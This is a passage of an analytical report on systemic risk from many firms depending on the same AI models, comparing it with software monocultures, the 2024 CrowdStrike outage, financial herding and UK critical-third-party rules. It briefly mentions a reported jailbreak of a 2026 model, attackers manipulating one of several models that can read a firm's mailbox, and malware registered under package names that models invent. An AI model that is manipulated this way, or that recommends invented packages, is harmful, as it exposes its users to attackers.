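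The nearest evidence comes from a single pipeline in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), in which one AI agent handed its work to another over thousands of automatically scored tasks. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed, and the correlation was 0.92. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the association. But the second agent worked from the first one's output, so errors in that output could have caused some of the joint failures, and both agents faced the same task. If two companies used the same model for different jobs, their errors would probably be much less correlated. The experiment gives no information about outages.

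Values from engineering don't transfer easily either. Lagos and Ávila put typical beta factors at 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share their design, environment or maintenance. Designers of such equipment deliberately keep components separate, which deployers of the same model have not done. Even in engineering the figures are uncertain. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that analysts generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often components fail from a common cause.

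Part of the difficulty is that the shared failure is rare. In the beta-factor example it happens on average once in 1,000 periods, which is nearly three years if a period is a day. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 days of records would contain no shared failure, and an estimate of r from such records would be close to zero. A low correlation over a few quiet years would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

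Providers could begin to estimate how often customers' requests fail together, because their logs show which customers' requests failed in the same hour. The estimate would be fair for outages but of little use for wrong answers, since a confident mistake looks like a success in the provider's log, and the customer may not know that it was a mistake either.

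## What did software monocultures show?

Ordinary software has a much longer record of shared failure than AI has, and security specialists have argued about that record for more than twenty years. Geer, Pfleeger and five colleagues made the classic case against depending on one product in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), which argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered society. They cited one estimate that Windows had 94% of American consumer sales in 2002 and another that its market share was above 97%.

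### Why one flaw reached most machines

Geer and colleagues thought that two kinds of attack could threaten a whole country. The first hits a target that is unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. Governments know where those are and can protect them. In the second, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) spreads through ordinary machines that nobody guards closely. A worm can spread only to computers with the flaw it exploits, and if nearly every computer runs Windows, nearly every computer has that flaw. Keeping spare computers doesn't help, because the spares have the same flaw.

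The worms Nimda and Slammer together attacked millions of Windows machines. Nimda could spread through any of five separate flaws, while Slammer relied on one for which a patch had existed for six months.

A post on the economics of monoculture by Freedom to Tinker (2004) argued that a popular product carries extra risk because it attracts more attackers and because infections spread through it faster. To illustrate the second effect with invented numbers, suppose each infected machine tries to infect ten others at random before somebody cleans it. If 95% of computers are vulnerable, each infected machine infects 9.5 more on average, and one infection leads to about 860 new ones in the third round. At 50%, the third round brings 125. Below 10%, each machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

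Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry, and claimed that this would remove the risk. In the example, this limit would slow the worm and spare the other half of the machines, but the outbreak would continue. Getting below 10% would take more than ten systems with equal shares. Bradner (2004) called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant" because he could see no way to find more than about three usable operating systems.

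Their argument about lock-in has held up better. People who exchange Microsoft Office documents need Office, so many organisations could not leave Windows. Microsoft also tied its programs closely together, which made the code larger and more complex, and therefore more prone to flaws and harder to repair safely. In 2003 Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days, but many home users didn't know how to install them. Operators of critical systems were afraid to alter a machine that worked, so the most important computers could stay vulnerable for longest.

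A weaker part of the report was its claim that Windows probably had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as rival systems, which was based on the amount of code, not a count of actual flaws. The report's publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, although both the association and the specialists said they had reached their conclusions independently.

### What the critics answered

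Critics replied that a company could protect itself without giving up Windows. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed to patching and careful configuration, and noted that a company with two operating systems has two sets of flaws to watch. Schneier, one of the seven specialists, later accepted part of the criticism in Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He argued that one system set up by experts is far safer than two set up by less skilled people. He also said that two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of South American potato.

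The most careful reply came from a workshop that Birman and Schneider held in October 2007 on a US Air Force plan to buy desktop computers with almost identical software. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reported the workshop's findings and divided attacks into three classes, according to what the attacker exploits.

| What the attacker exploits | One standard system | A mixture of systems |
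|---|---|---|
| Configuration: bad settings or unsafe additions on a machine | Safer, because experts can prepare one setup with care | Riskier, because somebody will set up some machine wrongly |
| Technology: a flaw in the software itself | Riskier, because one attack works everywhere | Safer, because an attack works on only some machines |
| Trust: machines that accept requests from their neighbours | Fewer different ways in | Riskier, because a break-in at any one machine opens a way to the rest |

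Geer and colleagues were right about technology attacks, which include most worms, and the critics were right about configuration attacks. Which type of attack matters more depends on how common each is. The workshop's participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, but they had no data on this.

Schneider's report recommended that the Air Force go ahead with the standard desktops and add *artificial diversity*. Each computer would run the same program but arrange it randomly in memory, so an attack written for one copy would usually fail on another. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, likewise concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence. By then Microsoft had announced such a feature for Windows Vista, and eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer felt vindicated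 by it. Both sides could reasonably claim the result, since customers kept a single product but attackers no longer faced identical copies of it.

In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis even proposed using software uniformity as a defence. Identical copies of a program would monitor for faults and attacks, and a copy that detected one would alert the others. The vendor could then repair every copy with the same patch.

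All of this assumed that the danger came from an attacker. Artificial diversity is also limited because, as Schneider's report stated, it often turns a break-in into a crash. That is worth accepting to protect a confidential file, but not in a system that has to keep running.

### The CrowdStrike failure

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with an update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early when the machine boots. CrowdStrike often sends Falcon new detection rules as data, without changing the program itself.

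CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon that could detect a new kind of attack. The rules for it had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with.
2. The tests did not reveal the mismatch. The test rules, and the first rules that customers received, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to look for the missing value.
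3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did require a particular value there. Its checking software approved the rule because it also assumed that there were 21 values.
4. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike sent the rule to its customers without testing it on a small group first. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* confirmed that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected.

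The 1988 Internet worm reached up to 6,000 of the 60,000 computers of its time, a far larger share than the 2024 outage affected, as Alec Muffett pointed out in a blog post on Microsoft's statement. But the machines affected in 2024 belonged largely to companies that ran essential services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air, and customers who could not reach banks or healthcare.

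The best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage comes from Parametrix, a company that sells cloud monitoring and insurance. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted about a quarter of these companies, including all the airlines and roughly three-quarters of the top banks and healthcare organisations. Airlines lost an average of $143 million each, compared with $6 million for manufacturers. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, healthcare lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion.

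Parametrix published its figure five days after the failure. The figure leaves out smaller firms, most foreign ones, and passengers and patients. Parametrix expected insurers to pay between $0.54 billion and $1.08 billion. Another firm, CyberCube, estimated $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion for the cyber insurance market, as CIO Dive reported.

Withdrawing the rule did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Each one had to be started in Windows' safe mode so that one file could be deleted, according to GeekWire. Technicians had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million computers would take about 2.1 million hours, a year's work for more than a thousand people. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers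 to help customers and worked with CrowdStrike on a faster method.

More than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include computers that never crashed, so probably less than 97% of the crashed computers were back online by 24 July.

### Was CrowdStrike critical without authority?

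Many airlines and hospitals had bought CrowdStrike's software to keep intruders out. None had decided that CrowdStrike should be able to stop its flights or appointments, and no regulator had approved the shared dependence that resulted. The case therefore supports the claim that a supplier can become critical through many separate purchases.

The CrowdStrike outage is a less clear example of aggregate criticality, because the customers had given CrowdStrike a great deal of technical power. A program in the kernel that accepts new instructions at any hour can stop the computer it runs on. For an airline whose check-in desks and crew schedules depended on those computers, that was a serious risk even if no other airline used the software. When a thousand companies bought the same software, they multiplied a risk that was already large for many of them.

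The loss estimates cover a single event, with no smaller one to compare it with, so they don't show whether harm grew faster than the number of failures. The repairs are better evidence that it did, because thousands of organisations needed technicians in the same few days.

The failure is also evidence against measuring concentration by market share alone. An economy-wide limit of 50% on any one operating system would not have caught a security product on less than 1% of Windows machines. Geer and colleagues proposed a limit within each industry, which would have come closer to catching it if the limit had also covered security software.

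CrowdStrike has since introduced staged deployment, in which a new rule goes to a small group of machines first and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. It also lets customers choose when and where to accept new rules. If the first group had been 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staging means the remaining computers wait longer for protection against a new attack. The critics' best argument was that a vendor can protect a whole monoculture with one quick patch, and the CrowdStrike update was that kind of patch.

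### What carries over to AI models

The case for staged release applies directly to AI models. A provider that changes a model's weights for all its customers at once gives up the chance to catch a defect while it affects only a few of them. A model can also pass its tests and later fail on a kind of input that nobody tried, just as CrowdStrike's defect sat on customers' computers for about five months until a rule used the 21st field.

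The warning about trust attacks also applies to AI models. A firm that gives three providers' models access to the same mailbox is less likely to be left without a working model in an outage, but an attacker needs to manipulate only one of them to read the mail. If each model had an independent 5% chance of being manipulated in a year, the chance of at least one being manipulated would be about 14%. Keeping a second model disconnected until the firm needs it avoids most of this extra risk.

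Errors in an AI model are harder to repair than the CrowdStrike fault was. CrowdStrike found the missing value and added a check for it within six days. A model has no equivalent line of code to fix, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of weights acting together. Changing some of them to correct one answer may leave similar errors in place or alter answers that were right.

A provider does have one advantage over CrowdStrike. If a new version of a model on its own servers turns out to be faulty, the provider can restore the old one for every customer without anyone visiting a machine. But an insurer would still have to reopen every claim that the faulty version had handled, and it would first need to know that something was wrong. A Windows crash is obvious at once, whereas a model that misreads claims keeps returning answers that look normal.

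Switching AI models is probably easier than switching operating systems. A company leaving Windows in 2003 had to replace programs, convert files and retrain staff, whereas a deployer changing models mainly has to adjust and retest the instructions it gives the model. Switching would become harder if providers tied their models closely to office software or to customers' stored data, as Microsoft tied Office to Windows.

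### Invented software packages

Programmers usually rely on some ready-made components, called packages, which they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. This is mostly a nuisance, because the download fails, but somebody could register the invented name and put harmful code under it. The download would then succeed, and the mistake would no longer be obvious to the programmer.

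*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 pieces of code generated by 16 models. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist, and the invented ones included 205,474 different names. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. The randomness in a model's answers is therefore a poor substitute for artificial diversity, because many errors recur from run to run.

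However, only 19% of the names came from more than one of the 16 models, so switching models would usually have avoided a particular invented package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models from four providers and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named were invented. All five models invented the same 104 names, out of 2,282 in total. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned them from the same public tutorials, in which case corrections by one provider would not help the others' customers.

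The evidence on newer models is mixed. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 21 invented JavaScript packages among 325, and each appeared only once, which suggests isolated errors. But a sample of 325 is too small to tell us much about rare names that recur across hundreds of thousands of requests. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models accepted a false name in response to a single request, but the user had supplied that name.

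So far, few people seem to have exploited the errors. Within six months, people had registered real packages under about 1% of the names in Churilov's study, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The list was accidentally public during that period. This had no detectable effect, but the study could have detected only a large one.

Attempts to fix invented package names show how a model's defect differs from CrowdStrike's. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes the problem as an unreliable boundary between real and plausible names, so replacing one wrong name with a right one does not fix it. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead aims to eliminate invented names by checking them as the model writes. This is possible because the registries list every real package, whereas an insurer has no such list of correct readings for its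 claim documents. Even for packages, checking that a name exists offers no protection once somebody has registered it with harmful code.

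## What does finance teach about firms that fail together?

The CrowdStrike outage began with a defect, but financial firms have sometimes got into trouble together without one, because they all made the same reasonable decision. Economists studied this long before anyone worried about shared AI models, and their work provides much of the evidence that harm can grow faster than the number of firms in trouble.

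### Systemic alone or as part of a herd

Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009), in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, argued that before the crisis of 2007–9, bank supervisors made a basic mistake in trying to keep the financial system safe by keeping each bank safe. A bank that sells an asset when it becomes riskier is being prudent, but if many banks do this at once, the price collapses. Every holder then takes a loss, including banks that sold nothing, and some of those may have to sell too.

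One proposal sorts firms by how closely trouble at one goes with trouble at others, whether the firm causes the others' trouble or just gets into trouble at the same time. An "individually systemic" firm is so large or well connected that no government would let it fail. A firm that is "systemic as part of a herd" may be too small to worry anyone on its own, but it tends to get into trouble when many others do.

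| Type of firm | Example | Supervision of the firm itself | Extra rules to protect the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually systemic | Very large, highly connected banks | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic as part of a herd | Hedge funds with heavy borrowing | Very limited | Some |
| Large, with little borrowing | Insurers and pension funds | Full | No |
| Very small | Small firms without borrowing | Minimal rules of conduct | No |

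A firm's activities matter more here than its legal form. AIG was an insurance company, but Brunnermeier and colleagues grouped it with the biggest banks because it sold so many contracts that paid out when borrowers defaulted.

One illustration of a herd is a country with *n* banks, each holding an identical fraction 1/*n* of all the loans. If one fails, the others probably will as well. Suppose that a single bank has £500 billion of loans and £25 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. If 6% of the loans go bad, it loses £30 billion and fails. If the bank is first split into 100 identical banks, each has £5 billion of loans and £250 million of capital. The same 6% loss costs each of them £300 million, and all 100 fail. In both cases, losses exceed capital by £5 billion. A supervisor might have called any one of the small banks harmless, and splitting the big bank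 would have helped only if the smaller banks had made different loans.

One measure suggested in finance is CoVaR. A firm's *value at risk* is the loss it should exceed only rarely, say in 1% of periods. CoVaR is the same figure for a trading partner or the whole financial sector, given that the firm is in difficulty. A rough equivalent for AI would be the average number of other deployers that fail in a period when a given one fails. For the thousand organisations with *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, about ten fail in an average period, but when a given organisation fails, about 108 others fail too on average.

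Brunnermeier and colleagues are not very worried about a bank that lends only to one kind of borrower in one region. It runs an obvious risk, but its failure is less likely to spread because it is unlike other banks. By the same reasoning, an insurer that uses an obscure AI model may take more risk with its own claims but add less to the industry's overall risk. A supervisor who steered every insurer towards the best-tested model would make each one safer but also make them more alike. The Systemic Risk Centre (2015) made this objection to risk models that regulators approve for all banks. Banks that must use the same standard model will analyse a shock in the same way, and may then all sell together.

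Brunnermeier and colleagues disagreed about how closely to supervise the members of a herd. Some wanted each firm to face the usual checks on its own risks. Others saw no grounds for interfering with a firm that cannot hurt the system alone, and would have applied only simple limits on borrowing and perhaps on growth. The same disagreement would arise over a law firm that uses a model to sort its email. Inspecting that one firm is hard to justify, but inspecting none of the firms that use the model would leave their combined exposure unaddressed.

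### Too many to fail

In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) offered a reason why banks might choose to be alike. In their model, two banks each lend to one of two industries. If one bank fails, the other can buy it and manage its loans well. If both fail, only outsiders remain to buy the loans, and they would manage them worse, so two failures harm society much more than twice as much as one. The regulator may then do better to rescue the banks, and because they expect this, they might choose to lend to the same industry.

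Two banks that expect a rescue only if both fail may have a reason to lend to the same industry. Suppose each industry independently has a 10% chance of collapse, and that buying a failed rival is worth 10 to a bank's owners while a rescue is worth 30. If the banks lend to different industries, each has a 9% chance of buying its rival and a 1% chance of a rescue, worth 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 on average. If they lend to the same industry, neither can buy the other, but each has a 10% chance of a rescue, worth 3 on average. Each bank's chance of failure is 10% either way. With these probabilities, the banks do better lending to the same industry whenever a rescue is worth more to them than a purchase.

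The regulator could promise never to rescue anyone, but nobody would believe it, because a rescue is the cheaper option once both banks have failed. It could also take most of the owners' shares when it rescues them. That works until the owners have so little left that they no longer care whether the bank makes good loans.

Small banks have the strongest incentive to do what other banks do. A small bank can't afford to buy a big one that fails, so it gains little by surviving alone. A big bank does better by being different, because it can then buy the small one when it fails. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study by Jain and Gupta of American lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, which found that regional banks had followed the decisions of 24 large ones.

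A law firm that buys an AI model has little reason to expect a government rescue, so this part of the theory applies poorly to AI. Acharya and Yorulmazer also discuss another motive, from work by Rajan, that applies better. Investors judge a bank's bad results less harshly when the whole sector has done badly. Similarly, an insurance executive whose claims system fails on the same day as everyone else's can blame the provider, but one who had picked an unusual supplier would have to explain the choice to the board. This may give smaller deployers a reason to copy larger ones, although this is only a conjecture about how firms buy AI.

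### August 2007

In August 2007 some hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost a lot of money within a few days, while most other investors noticed nothing unusual. Many of these funds were *market-neutral*, meaning that they sold a dollar of borrowed shares for each dollar of other shares they bought. A general rise or fall in the market should therefore have affected them little.

Hedge funds rarely disclose their holdings, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this type, which bought the previous day's worst performers and sold the best. They calculated its results with an ordinary amount of borrowing and again at 8:1 leverage, where each dollar of the fund's own money supports four dollars of purchases and four of sales.

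| Day | Ordinary borrowing (2:1) | Heavy borrowing (8:1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo think the trouble started when a large fund or a bank's trading desk sold a portfolio of shares in a hurry. The seller may have needed cash because of losses on American mortgages, and shares were the easiest thing to sell. Its sales lowered the prices of the shares it had owned, and buying back the shares it had borrowed raised theirs. Other funds had made the same bets, so they lost money on both sides, even though the main American share index rose that Tuesday and Wednesday.

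By Thursday morning, many funds had probably reached limits set by their lenders or their own rules, which forced them to cut their positions. They made the same trades as the original seller, which moved prices further against everyone who still held those positions. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk both prudent and disastrous.

On Friday the prices bounced back. A fund that had borrowed heavily and started Tuesday with $100 million would have had about $75 million left on Thursday night. By the end of Friday it would have recovered to about $93 million if it had kept its full positions, but to only $84 million if it had halved them first. The main reason to think a hurried sale caused the losses is that prices rebounded so quickly, since bad news about the companies themselves would have moved prices for longer.

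Real funds lost money too. According to press reports that Khandani and Lo collected, one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week, and a Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August.

Several things had made the funds alike. They had found the same patterns in the same historical data. Many also used standard risk models from a few vendors, including MSCI/BARRA and Northfield, and Khandani and Lo thought these models would almost certainly give the funds common exposures. Competition had also reduced profits, so by 2007 a fund following the simulated strategy needed leverage of almost 9:1 to earn what it had earned at 2:1 in 1998. The same strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management got into trouble.

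Khandani and Lo (2008) examined records of individual trades in a second paper with nearly the same title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* They found signs that somebody had been selling such portfolios since July, and concluded that market-makers, the traders who normally buy what others want to sell, had pulled back from 8 August. So less help was available just when the funds needed it, much as a staffing agency might struggle to help on the day its own model fails. Both papers rest on simulations and indirect evidence, and Khandani and Lo ask readers to be sceptical.

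If this explanation is right, no fund's model had to be faulty for the losses to occur. A supervisor could have tested each model separately and passed them all, because the danger came from the number of funds following similar advice with borrowed money, which a test of one model does not measure.

### Could shared AI models do the same?

Gensler and Bailey (2020) argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that wide adoption of deep learning, the method behind foundation models, might make the financial system more uniform and more connected, even though it can find patterns that older statistics miss. Gensler later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Vereckey's summary, *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, quotes the paper's central claim about data, that "models built on the same datasets are likely to generate highly correlated predictions".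 Firms that act on those predictions would crowd into the same trades.

Data is one of five routes that Gensler and Bailey describe. Firms may also share a model's design, which Gensler and Bailey compare to the way investors before 2008 relied on three credit-rating agencies to judge complicated mortgage securities. Models at different firms might come to coordinate, and regulators might not recognise this until afterwards. Chatbots that give standard investment advice could send many customers in the same direction. The fifth route is regulation, since new technology companies with fewer rules to follow would probably adopt these models first, and risky activity might move to those companies.

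Gensler and Bailey present all this as a hypothesis, and August 2007 is some evidence for it, because the funds did share data and risk models. But for correlated predictions to cause this kind of damage, firms must also act on them in the same market at about the same time, with positions large enough to move prices. The damage is worse if the firms have borrowed heavily. Banks that use a foundation model to summarise customer complaints aren't trading on its output, even if their summaries are very similar.

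Firms could also mistake similar models for different ones. In the Bank of England working paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) trained slightly different deep learning models on the same data. The models made similar predictions, but the explanations for those predictions differed. Two lenders that compared explanations for refused loans might conclude that their systems were independent, and then refuse the same people.

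Concern about concentration has since moved from trading to suppliers. As SEC chair, Gensler warned about an economy relying on a handful of foundation models. According to Eastern Eye, Moody's, one of the three agencies in his example from 2008, warned in August 2026 of "systemic dependency", its term for the risk of a shared outage. It also warned of "vendor dependence", in which a few dominant providers could raise the price of models banks can no longer do without. A price rise wouldn't stop any bank from working, but it would show how hard the model was to replace. Moody's expects regulators to pay more attention to resilience and supplier concentration as AI adoption grows.

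### How the law picks out shared suppliers

Financial regulators used to deal with suppliers mainly through the firms that hired them. Each bank had to manage its own contracts, and nobody was responsible for a supplier that served all of them. British law now lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if disruption to its services could put at risk UK financial stability or confidence in the financial system. According to Mondaq (2026), this power comes from section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which Parliament amended in 2023.

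The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the relevant companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Paypers reports that the Treasury added five more in November: the asset manager BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg, and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply payments or other financial technology. The government expects the total to remain small, although the law sets no limit (National Law Review, 2026).

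The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European supervisory authorities had designated 19 suppliers under it by July 2026.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the British list, although both supply many financial firms. Google develops leading models, but the Treasury designated its cloud company, and the regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic to finance. Those services may not include Google's models.

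A designated supplier must identify and manage the risks to its critical services. It must also keep regulators and customers informed, especially during a major incident, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Bank and the two other regulators can demand information, assess the supplier's resilience, and write and enforce rules for it. Banks and insurers remain responsible for their own arrangements, including plans for coping without the supplier.

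In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury use the regime for AI and cloud providers that it considered critical to the sector. The committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, and should watch closely in the meantime. This cautious position fits the evidence that British financial firms mostly use AI for jobs with limited authority. However, waiting works only if somebody measures how fast dependence is growing, and firms often cannot tell which model is inside a product they buy.

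The regime is better suited to outages than to the other ways a shared model could fail, because its purpose is to keep critical services running. A model that misreads claims every day without interruption still meets that goal, so resilience rules alone may not catch its errors. What happened in August 2007 would also have been hard to catch, since the funds' shared risk models kept working throughout. BlackRock's designation is a test case because many institutions use its Aladdin platform to manage investments. Supervisors can check that Aladdin stays online without checking whether its users are reaching the same conclusions.

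The Treasury also publishes its list of critical suppliers. Brunnermeier and colleagues had planned to recommend publishing the list of systemic firms, but decided against it because they feared that firms would change their behaviour to get onto the list or stay off it. Banks might similarly treat designation as a mark of quality and move more business to the listed suppliers, which would add to the concentration that prompted the list. But publication also lets banks see which suppliers the authorities consider critical and check their own exposure.

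### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

In August 2007 a fund could lose money without trading, because someone else's sales changed the value of what it held. Most deployers of a shared AI model aren't connected in this way. If one law firm's email sorter fails, the failure doesn't affect another firm's. An outage at their shared provider stops both, but once the provider is running again, there is no chain of sales to prolong the disruption.

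Brunnermeier and colleagues make the same distinction between banks and other businesses. When a car company fails, its rivals usually gain because they have one competitor fewer. When a bank fails, its rivals often suffer because banks lend to each other and hold the same assets. A law firm or a shop is like the car company, but its rivals gain only if they can still serve its customers. If every insurer in a town uses the same model to process claims, an outage leaves no unaffected insurer to take over the work, just as no healthy bank is left to buy the failed ones in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model. Joint failure then does disproportionate harm even if prices play no part.

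Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list the main sources of systemic risk in finance as common exposures, lack of substitutability, interconnectedness, leverage, and mismatches between what firms owe at short notice and what they can sell quickly. Almost any group of deployers that shares a model has a common exposure, and many would struggle to replace the model quickly. They have much less in common with leveraged funds, because no lender can force a deployer to abandon a working model. Lenders can force a leveraged fund to sell assets by requiring it to put up more of its own money. According to figures in Brunnermeier and colleagues' report, lenders wanted borrowers to put up 3–5% of the value of one type of loan-backed security in April 2007 and 50–60% in August 2008. A fund with $5 of its own could hold $100 of these securities at 5% but only $10 at 50%, so it would have had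 to sell nine-tenths of them.

Firms that rely on AI models can also have a mismatch between quick promises and slow resources. An insurer promises to pay claims within days, but might need months to rehire the people who used to process them by hand. Brunnermeier and colleagues thought the British bank Northern Rock might have survived with the same loans if it had borrowed for longer terms. The insurer might likewise get through a long outage with the same model if it kept more trained staff.

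Suspicion can also spread among deployers much as it does among banks. Lenders who see one bank fail may withdraw money from similar-looking banks. This happened less after the fraud at Barings, because the cause was specific to that bank. Other insurers could likewise carry on if one insurer's mistakes came from its own badly written instructions. But if the mistakes came from the model's weights, customers and regulators would reasonably doubt every insurer that used the model, including those that had made no mistakes yet.

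Prices do link some firms that deploy AI. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*. Simulated markets of AI traders suggest the same. So far the risk is limited in Britain, where few financial firms expect to let AI agents execute trades.

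The connection might come from the customers instead. According to Eastern Eye, Moody's warned that AI could make it much easier for savers to compare accounts and move their money to whichever bank pays more. If millions of savers used assistants built on one model, and the model recommended leaving a particular bank, the bank could lose its deposits very quickly. This could happen even if each saver made a sensible choice about a small sum and the model had no authority over anyone's account. Gensler and Bailey described this chatbot route, which requires neither a defect in the model nor any borrowing by its users.

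Finance also has emergency help that AI lacks. Companies in trouble can draw on credit from their banks, and banks can turn to the central bank, which can create money the same day. No public body can produce trained claims staff or spare computing capacity that quickly. Recovery may also be slower for AI. The quantitative funds' losses largely reversed on the Friday because the companies whose shares they held had not changed, whereas a claim that a model wrongly refused stays refused until somebody reopens the file.

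## What happens when a shared model is withdrawn or goes down?

Deployers that lose a model have to find their own replacement. Two interruptions in 2026 are especially useful for seeing how well they manage. In June, a government order cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's newest models for nearly three weeks, and in September, three competing services failed on the same morning.

### The June withdrawal

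Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to DW. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went mostly to vetted organisations.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality, so American firms with no foreign staff lost the models too. They called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

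The government was apparently worried about a *jailbreak*, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Whoever was right, customers who had no part in the dispute lost a model that was working normally.

Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Officials had in effect decided during the interruption which users needed the model most.

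Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks sensitive requests before they reach the model, and Anthropic warned that it might stop some legitimate coding work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. BridgeMind, a group that tests models on programming tasks, said Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and blamed the filter for passing too many tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those scores. Still, a deployer that had tested the original version would have been wise to test again.

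The June case shows how quickly and completely a withdrawal can reach a model's users, but it is weak evidence about deep dependence because Fable 5 was only three days old. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but so soon after release that figure reflects access more than reliance. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most users could go back to what they had been using the week before. The firms most at risk were probably those whose software adopted the newest model automatically. A security director claimed in TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* that many organisations had lost a "business-critical capability", but he named none, and few could have let staff go or redesigned their work in three days.

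An order covering all of a provider's models, or a model that had been in use for years, would be a much harder test. A government could also restrict several providers at once. DW reported that officials asked OpenAI, too, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request applied to a launch, so existing users lost nothing, but having accounts at two American providers would not protect a firm from a US government decision that covers both.

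### The September outages

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half. Grok belongs to xAI, which SpaceX owns. The times below are Pacific time and come mainly from WIRED and from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

| Service | Trouble began | Provider reported recovery | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | "Infrastructure issues" |
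| Grok | 6:30 am | 10:05 am | Outage at the Memphis computing centre |
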